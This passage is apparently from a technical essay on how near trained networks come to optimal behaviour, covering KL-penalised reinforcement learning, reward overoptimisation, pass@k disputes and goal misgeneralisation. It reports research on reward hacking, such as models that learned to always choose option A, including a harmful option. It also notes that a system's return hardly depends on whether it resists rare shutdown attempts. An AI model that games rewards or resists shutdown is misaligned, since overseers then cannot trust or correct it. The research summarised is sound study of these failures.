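In *Meta-Trained Agents Implement Bayes-Optimal Agents*, Mikulik and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on prediction tasks of this kind and on tasks that involve choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown rewards. The exact optimum is known for both kinds of task, and the networks' behaviour was close to it. The researchers also learned a translation between the networks' internal states and those of the exact solution, and found that each system could approximately simulate the other. This suggests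 that the networks keep track of roughly the same information as the exact solution, in addition to behaving similarly.

Transformers can come just as close. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), Naman Agarwal, Dalal and Misra gave small transformers tasks with too many possible answers to memorise. In one task, the network is shown pairs from a hidden one-to-one matching, one after another, and has to predict the next partner. If three partners remain, the best prediction gives each a probability of one third. The transformers came within about a thousandth of a bit of the correct probabilities, while the errors of simpler networks of similar size were orders of magnitude larger. Both kinds of network were trained on the same data with the same objective, so the difference came from the architecture.

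#### Missing the optimum in a useful direction

The best predictor for the training data is not always the best one for new tasks, and a network may end up closer to the latter. For example, suppose the task is to predict y from x, where y = wx plus random noise, and every training sequence has a slope w of either −1 or 1. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this training distribution weights the two slopes by how well they fit the examples, and after 16 examples it puts nearly all the weight on one of them. If a new sequence has a slope of 0.3, this predictor still puts nearly all the weight on 1, and more examples only increase that weight.

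Ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line and shrinks its slope slightly towards zero, doesn't assume that there are only two slopes. With 16 examples at x = 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, its estimate for the new sequence is about 0.3, with a typical error of 0.12 due to noise. Its errors are the same size on the training slopes, where the other predictor makes almost none, so it is worse on the training distribution but much better outside it.

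Raventós and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment with transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task had eight slopes instead of one, and they varied the number of different training tasks from a handful to about a million. With few tasks, the transformer behaved like the optimal predictor for those tasks and failed on new ones. Above a threshold of roughly ten thousand tasks in the basic set-up, it behaved like ridge regression. It was then measurably worse than the optimum on its training tasks, but it solved tasks it had never seen. Someone who assumed that it would match the optimal predictor for the training distribution would have wrongly predicted that it would fail on new tasks.

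Two papers from 2025 help explain why. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues) describes training as a trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the solution simple. A predictor specialised to the training tasks must store them all, which takes 80,000 numbers for 10,000 tasks with eight slopes each. The rule for ridge regression stays the same however many tasks there are. The paper's model closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training without using the networks' weights. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll and colleagues) reports that at intermediate numbers of tasks, a transformer first behaves like ridge regression and later specialises in its training tasks. The inductive bias towards the simpler rule can therefore be temporary, and a network's distance from the optimum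 may depend on when training stops.

#### Testing language models without knowing the optimum

Language models trained on real text can be tested indirectly. If a predictor of coin flips is Bayes-optimal, its current probability of heads equals the average of what that probability would be after the next flip, weighted by the probabilities it gives to heads and tails. After three heads in four flips, for example, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7, and the average of these, weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, is 2/3. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested several language models of the time for this property and found violations.

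They concluded that the models do not learn from a prompt as a Bayesian would. But the test assumes that the order of the flips doesn't matter, which is true of real coins but not necessarily of text about them. People who invent a sequence of flips tend to switch between heads and tails too often, so even the best possible predictor of human writing might fail the test.

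## How close does reinforcement learning bring a language model to its optimum?

Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to give answers that earn a high reward. The optimal policy depends on whether the objective includes a KL penalty.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

When developers train a model on human feedback, the usual objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here y is an answer drawn from the policy π, r(y) is its reward, π₀ is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty. In the examples below, the reference is the base model, a model trained only to predict text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the optimal policy is

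π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The formula multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r(y)/β), and dividing by Z makes the results add up to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof with β kept explicit. Written as a sum over answers, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(y) = β ln Z + β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)). If we substitute this for the reward, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

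J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and only π* has zero divergence from π*, so π* is the only optimum. A policy's regret on this objective is β times its divergence from π*.

The warehouse robot with a penalty of weight 3 followed this formula when it turned right 73 per cent of the time. Dividing its returns of 9 and 6 by the weight gives 3 and 2, so the two equal reference probabilities are multiplied by e³ and e². The probability of turning right is then e³/(e³ + e²), or about 0.73.

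Suppose one answer to a prompt earns a reward of 1 and has a base probability of 0.01, while all other answers earn 0. If β is 1, the rewarded answer's weight is 0.01 × e = 0.027 against 0.99 for the others, so its optimal probability is 2.7 per cent. If β is 0.1, its weight is 0.01 × e¹⁰ = 220, so its optimal probability is 99.6 per cent.

| Base probability of the right answer | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 0.1 | Optimal probability, β = 0.04 |
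|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 2.7% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | over 99.99% |
| One in a billion | 0.0000003% | 0.002% | 98.6% |

Moving all the probability onto an answer with base probability p incurs a KL penalty of β × ln(1/p). With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 for the one-in-a-hundred answer, well below the reward of 1. For the one-in-a-billion answer it is 2.07, so the optimal policy hardly ever gives that answer, even though no other answer earns any reward. If a model trained on this objective keeps failing on a prompt, we can't tell from the failures alone whether training reached the optimum.

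Korbak and colleagues compare the formula to Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They use the comparison to separate two ways training can go wrong: the developers may have specified a bad target distribution, or the network may approximate a good one poorly. They add that a network may be unable to represent the target distribution.

### Without the penalty

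If β is zero, any policy that gives only the highest-reward answers is optimal, however improbable those answers were under the base model. Korbak and colleagues object that this makes the model degenerate. If the reward measures how inoffensive a text is, and one sentence scores higher than all others, the optimal policy produces that sentence every time. Neither perfect exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent this.

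Degeneracy matters less if the only concern is whether an answer is right. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer to a math problem or runs its code against tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) leave out the KL penalty in this setting in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, in line with other large-scale training reports.

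An optimal policy then solves every training problem on every attempt. Many policies do this, and all earn the same reward. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, worked out which one training selects in a simplified model, where the policy first picks a strategy and then an answer. Suppose a problem has three valid strategies, with base probabilities of 6, 3 and 1 per cent. With a vanishingly small penalty, the trained policy uses them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. With no penalty, it ends up using only the first and earns the same full reward.

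Real training runs stop well short of full reward, even on the problems they train on. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 mathematical problems without a KL penalty. Its success rate on those problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent. If the answer key is correct, the optimum is 100 per cent, so the regret is 0.575. A network of that size could presumably memorise 2,000 answers, so capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained for 20 passes through a standard set of competition problems and reached a success rate of only 77 per cent on them.

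A small penalty doesn't explain such failures either. Yue and colleagues also tried a penalty weight β of 0.001 and found about the same success rate on single attempts. By the formula above, a weight that small multiplies the probability of a right answer by about 10⁴³⁴ relative to wrong ones, so the optimum would solve practically every problem even with this penalty.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

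Developers sometimes have good reason to stop short of the optimum. If the goal is to please people, no program can check the answer, so the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so the policy that maximises the reward may not be the one people like best.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

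The score from the small reward model kept rising during training, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

R = d × (a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.4, for instance, the true reward peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is about 20, and it is back at its starting value when the divergence is about 148.

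Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher true rewards. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same divergence from the starting policy. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, because that reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may be sensitive to the training settings.

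However, divergence is a poor measure of how hard a method has optimised. Sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, without training the model, gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needs a larger divergence than sampling does for the same improvement, because part of the change in the policy is unrelated to reward.

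Later work extended these results without contradicting the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies that relationship.

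### Does training add abilities that the base model lacked?

The best-known dispute about reinforcement learning on language models concerns a different limit, namely whether training enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. Yue and colleagues investigated this by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

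Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5 per cent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent, but its pass@256 is almost exactly 100 per cent. If the trained model always solves the first problem and never the second, its pass@1 and pass@256 are both 50 per cent. Training has increased the average reward tenfold, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems, even with 256 attempts.

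Yue and colleagues found this pattern across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems with 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what such training can achieve, but that learning from a stronger model's answers does not have this limit.

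They then used the base model's pass@256 as a practical estimate of the best that training could do, and compared six training algorithms with it. On held-out problems of the same kind, every algorithm's pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below this estimate. This is strong evidence that the trained policies earn much less reward than they could. However, pass@256 is not the optimum, because a policy that maximised the reward would also solve problems that the base model fails 256 times in a row. Part of the gap may also come from poor generalisation to new problems.

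#### Lucky guesses

One reply is that pass@k gives the base model too much credit, because a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that also requires correct reasoning, and argues that training does promote it.

The objection is fair for mathematics, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school-level exercises, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the curves cross in the same way in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

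#### Problems gained and lost

The total number of problems solved doesn't show which ones a model gained or lost in training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared trained models with their starting models problem by problem, with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. In the table, a problem counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
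|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron, 14 billion parameters | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but both are few compared with the problems that the models solved both before and after training. Training mainly improved reliability. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL succeeded on 96 per cent of first attempts, compared with 12 per cent for its starting model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

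Wu and colleagues point out that a network of this kind never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so strictly speaking, training can't add or remove possible answers. But it can raise an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in ten, which to a user is the same as a new ability.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen and colleagues explain why a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. Training typically samples about eight answers to each problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further updates on that problem can't add to pass@256, but they still concentrate the policy on the answers it already gives most often. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks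 rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable early in training. Luck could explain part of this, since a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 in a row. More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which they updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, so that each update could only make wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

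#### Results from 2026

Cheng and colleagues found that the direction of the change depends on the task, the training data and the base model. After training on mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model usually had a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024 on mathematical benchmarks, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

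The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per problem, down from 3.24 before training. Yet 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same problem. In one programming task, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. Sixteen samples are too few to show that the base model would never have used binary search. Cheng and colleagues prove that pass@k can rise or fall for large k even if training only changes how often the model picks each of its existing strategies.

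Chess is a cleaner test because the best move is known. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made correct moves that the model already preferred more likely. On hard ones, it raised some correct moves from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Training therefore moved the policy closer to the optimum in some positions and further from it in others.

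These results supersede Yue and colleagues' strongest conclusion, that training cannot take a model beyond what its base model can do. However, the pattern they observed on mathematical benchmarks still holds. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports it again and stresses that training can destroy abilities the base model had. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes a model's final output probabilities rather than its internal representations of errors in arithmetic. That fits the view that training mostly reweights answers the model could already produce, but reweighting can still make a very rare correct answer common.

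### What happens as compute grows

Perhaps training falls short only because it ends too soon. Khatri and colleagues tested how success rates on held-out mathematical problems grow with compute, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the initial success rate and A is the level that the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 90 per cent of the gain at three times M and 99 per cent at ten times M.

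"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" reports training a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours in its longest run. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well. In a comparison of training recipes, the paper's own recipe had the highest fitted ceiling, a success rate of 0.61.

That ceiling is well below 1, the success rate of an optimal policy, and it depends on the training method. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling of an earlier recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the error margin of 0.02. Both runs used the same problems and architecture, so the lower ceiling reflected the training procedure. Allowing longer answers and using a larger model also raised the ceiling. A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached even the best policy its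 network can represent.

Work from 2026 makes it less certain where, or whether, such curves level off within a practical budget. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the curve above and a straight line to two runs. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they nearly doubled the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off. The straight line can't continue forever, because a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

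Shen and colleagues used the straight line for most of their chess models because their runs were too short to locate a ceiling. The loss at the end of pretraining predicted the success rate after reinforcement learning very well, and the prediction improved as they used more compute for reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster. So with any realistic amount of compute, how close a model gets to full reward depends heavily on where it starts, even though the optimum doesn't depend on the starting point when there is no penalty.

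### Language models in bandit problems

A model can solve a mathematics problem without learning from earlier rewards, whereas a bandit problem tests whether it can explore within a task. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a set of buttons with unknown average rewards and allowed them 50 presses. The prompt included the results of earlier presses. They compared the models with UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that favours buttons that have given high rewards or that it has seldom tried.

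The models chose greedily, settling on the best of the few buttons they had tried. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried four on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried six or seven. The largest model often failed to act on its own calculations. When the researchers told it to work out the UCB values first, it identified the right button 87 per cent of the time, but it pressed that button in only 21 per cent of those cases. In 58 per cent of them, it pressed the best button it had already tried.

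Reinforcement learning reduced the models' total losses over the 50 presses. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried 12 per cent more of the buttons but still explored less than UCB. An extra reward during training for pressing an untried button increased the share the model tried from 50 to 70 per cent. UCB isn't exactly optimal for such a short task either. With 20 buttons, the two larger models had smaller losses than UCB after 50 presses, which Schmied and colleagues attributed to the small number of presses.

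The same training brought the smallest model to the optimum in one test. In noughts and crosses against a strong search program, its average result rose from −0.95 to 0, where −1 is a loss and 0 is a draw, and no player can do better than a draw against perfect play. Against an opponent that moved at random, its average rose from 0.15 to 0.75, but a perfect player would win more often.

Gemma 2 is far weaker than current models, so the size of these gaps may be out of date. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model to imitate UCB instead of rewarding it for its own choices, its losses were about as small as UCB's. The smallest model's gap therefore arose because reinforcement learning had failed to find a policy that explores well, even though the network was capable of one.

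## Does a policy that scores nearly optimally behave like the optimal policy?

KataGo's losses to its adversaries show that a policy can score extremely well and still blunder in positions that training rarely produced. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the performance-difference lemma, an exact formula that connects a policy's score to its individual mistakes.

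### Regret as a sum of mistakes

The cost of an action is the return it gives up, assuming optimal play afterwards. In the warehouse, with the original rewards and γ at 0.9, turning left at the junction costs 9 − 6 = 3. Turning back in the corridor costs 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9. The lemma implies that a policy's regret is the sum of the costs of its mistakes, weighted by how often it makes them:

regret = Σ γᵗ × P(state s at step t) × π(a | s) × cost(s, a),

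where the sum runs over all steps t, states s and actions a, and the probabilities are those that arise when the policy itself is acting. For episodes of a fixed length without discounting, Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a version that drops the factor γᵗ.

We can see why the lemma holds by tracking the rewards so far plus the optimal value of the current state through a single episode. This sum is the best total still achievable, and it starts at the optimal return. On average, an optimal action leaves it unchanged, and a mistake lowers it by the expected return that mistake loses. At the end, the sum is the return actually earned, so on average its total drop equals the sum of these losses.

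Suppose the robot makes each of its two possible mistakes one time in ten. With later visits discounted, it visits the junction 1.08 times per episode and the corridor 0.87 times. Its regret is therefore 1.08 × 0.1 × 3 + 0.87 × 0.1 × 1.9, or about 0.49.

### Rare mistakes and cheap ones

Suppose the best possible return is 1, and a certain state comes up once in 100,000 episodes. A mistake in that state reduces the episode's return to 0. A policy that always makes this mistake but is otherwise optimal has a regret of 1/100,000 × 1 = 0.00001, so it still earns 99.999 per cent of the best possible return.

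Testing may not reveal the problem either, since the state has a 37 per cent chance of never coming up in 100,000 test episodes. If the system then runs a million episodes a day, it will fail in about ten of them. Similarly, if operators try to switch a system off in one training episode in 100,000, its average return hardly depends on whether it resists.

Kakade and Langford noted that the return used in training is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". They proposed starting training episodes from a more even spread of states, so that mistakes in rare states would count for more.

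A policy with small regret can't often make serious mistakes on its training distribution. If its regret is ε (ignoring discounting), it can make mistakes that reduce the return by c or more at most ε/c times per episode on average. With a regret of 0.00001, mistakes that lose half the return can happen at most once in 50,000 episodes on average.

A policy can deviate from the optimal policy at every step and still score nearly optimally if each deviation loses little reward, as with the robot that always went to a near shelf worth 8.9. If a policy picks an action that loses 0.0000001 of reward at every step of a 100-step episode, its regret is again 0.00001. Someone who knows only the score can't distinguish this policy from one that plays perfectly except for a disaster every 100,000 episodes.

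Game-playing networks change their choices a great deal without any visible effect on their scores. DQN normally takes the action with the highest estimated return. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared these choices before and after a single update on Atari games, and found that they changed in about 10 per cent of states. Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, they still changed in about 5 per cent. Over a full run of ten million updates, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 per cent of states, the median guess was 1,000.

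Most of these changes were between actions with different effects. But churn fell substantially under an algorithm that widens the gap between the estimated values of the best action and the others, so near-ties seem to be part of the explanation. That fits the idea that many deviations lose little reward, although some of the changes may be real mistakes that a later update corrects. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) treats churn as a problem because unintended changes in the value estimates and in the policy feed into each other and bias later updates.

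### Many policies can be optimal

States that the policy never reaches in training, such as the corridor for a robot that always turns left, have a weight of zero in the lemma. Suppose a task has 1,000 states with four actions each, and training visits only 900 of them. For any optimal policy, about 10⁶⁰ policies choose the same actions in the 900 visited states, one for each combination of actions in the other 100, and all of them are optimal for the training objective. A prediction about what "the optimal policy" would do in one of those 100 states is therefore not well defined until someone specifies which optimal policy they mean.

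A network shares parameters across states, so its behavior in unvisited states is a by-product of what it learned in the visited ones. This sharing can make the network behave competently in new situations, but it can also make it do the wrong thing competently.

### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

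The coin had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

Researchers can also easily misidentify what such an agent has learned. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, which estimates the value of each situation during training, gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic ended up with different substitutes for the coin, even though they share most of their network and learned from the same rewards.

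*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from other kinds of system. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent could observe its own rewards, but it kept following the bot, collected repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy. In another example, the researchers gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, in which the model first asked for the unknown values. When they then gave it 6 + 2 to evaluate, it asked "What's 6?"

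Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires only that the system be capable of the intended task and behave in a way consistent with some unintended goal. The network need not represent a goal internally. They also warn that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples don't indicate how common it is.

### When a few training cases give the answer away

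In CoinRun, going right was exactly optimal in training because the coin was always at the right-hand end. If even one training level in a thousand had its coin elsewhere, going right would be only nearly optimal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a substitute goal conflict in a share α of training levels. If α is at most ε, some policy has a regret of at most ε in training but pursues the substitute perfectly after deployment. If the goals conflict in a share β of deployment levels, and pursuing the substitute there can reduce the return by more than C, the policy's regret after deployment exceeds β × C. With α at 0.01, β at 1 and C at 0.9, a policy can have a regret of 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 after deployment.

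The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so the paper also reports experiments on whether training finds one. An agent had to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, and in most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner. Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes. In a version where the cheese usually lay on a dish, the agent learned to follow the cheese instead of the dish when the two were apart in about 1 per cent of the training mazes.

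Unlike the failure in CoinRun, these failures occur because training stopped short of the optimum. If the cheese is outside the corner in 5 per cent of mazes, an agent that always runs to the corner loses up to 5 per cent of the available return. An optimal policy would go to the cheese. Training for much longer made the agents slightly more robust in the dish version.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues train the policy to minimise the largest regret that an adversary can cause by choosing the mazes, rather than to maximise the average return. A mistake that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary mazes then counts in full, because the adversary can choose that maze every time. They proved that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of the available mazes.

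Real training only approximates this. The strongest version succeeded even when just one maze in 100,000 was conflicting, the lowest positive share tested. But it relied on a program that computed the best possible return for each maze. When the researchers instead estimated that return from experience, one version of the method did worse than ordinary training on a task with keys and chests. The method also needs a way to generate conflicting situations and a reward that is correct in them.

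### Always choose A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models to answer them. In one set of runs, the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn full reward by solving the problem or by choosing A without reading it. In the control runs, the position of the correct answer varied. They then tested every model on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

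| Model | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, always A | Chose A, control | Chose A, always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 67% | 26% | 33% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 82% | 31% | 26% | 94% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent. The larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate and showed little preference for A after the same training. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model has 8 billion parameters and still collapsed.

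Models that collapsed could sometimes still do the maths. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, but answered A. On 66 per cent of the test questions, another language model judged that this model's reasoning supported the right answer but its choice was wrong. A stricter check, which only compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, put the figure at 19 per cent. Training had rewarded only the format and the final choice, not whether the choice followed from the reasoning.

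The habit also spread beyond maths. Asked to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work, the smallest model in the table chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 samples when it was option A and never when it was option B, so the position of the answer caused the choice, rather than a preference for violence. After 200 more training steps on maths questions with shuffled answers, the model still chose killing 70 per cent of the time when it was option A. This was a single question put to the most susceptible model, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

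### Do simple solutions win?

Choosing A and solving the problem earned the same reward, so the difference between the models has to come from inductive bias and from randomness in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of goal misgeneralisation doesn't predict which goal a system will learn, and think a better understanding of inductive bias might.

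A popular view is that training favours the simplest policy that fits. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that rely on simpler features or bring more frequent feedback. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea precise by treating learning as compression. The learner settles on the rule that minimises the combined length of the rule and the corrections needed where it is wrong.

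Suppose "go right" takes 10 bits to describe and fails in 2 per cent of levels, while "go to the coin" takes 1,000 bits. Recording which levels are exceptions to "go right" takes about 0.14 bits per level. After about 7,000 levels, these corrections take more than the 990 bits that the shorter rule saves, so the longer rule gives a shorter total description. If "go right" never fails, it needs no corrections and gives the shorter description however many levels there are. On this account, more training data helps only if some of it distinguishes the two rules, which is consistent with the effect of placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels.

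Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the order their theory predicts. The theory also implies that more data can do harm if it makes a complicated but unreliable cue worth learning.

#### Simple in which language?

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects to treating this preference as an example of a general principle of good reasoning. Mathematicians measure simplicity in several ways, such as smoothness or the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Each measure, including the language used to describe solutions, is a substantive assumption about which solutions are good. The rule "go to the coin" is short in a language that has a word for "coin" and long in one where the coin must be described pixel by pixel.

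Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently because colour was simpler for it than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze to find out why. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line, as if they were now choosing by shape.

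This happens because the agents receive each picture as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grids. An agent can therefore find the yellow line using either grid. An agent that uses the red grid finds a green line much harder to detect and goes to the gem, while one that uses the green grid may go to the green line.

The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the training mazes. If both inputs are equally simple, a preference for simplicity doesn't favor either one. Only one of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a few agents would probably miss such an outlier.

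None of this refutes the compression account, because researchers can choose whatever language suits the network. But the account yields firm predictions only if they know that language in advance, and for a large network they usually don't.

#### What the model has already learned

For a language model, what counts as simple also depends on earlier training. A model that can already solve school maths problems needs little change to keep doing so, which may be why the larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives a more direct example. Researchers trained one model on material that explained a preference for certain cheeses by their affordability, and another on material that explained it by pro-American values. They then trained both on the same examples of cheese preferences, and each model generalised to the value in its own earlier material.

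Emergent misalignment is harder to explain. A language model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner (Edward Turner, not the Turner of the power-seeking theorems) and colleagues (2026) asked why models don't learn only to give bad medical advice. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an online account of the work, the researchers describe reaching this narrow solution by adding a KL penalty that preserved the model's behaviour on other topics. But they found the general solution more stable and more efficient, and ordinary training leads to it.

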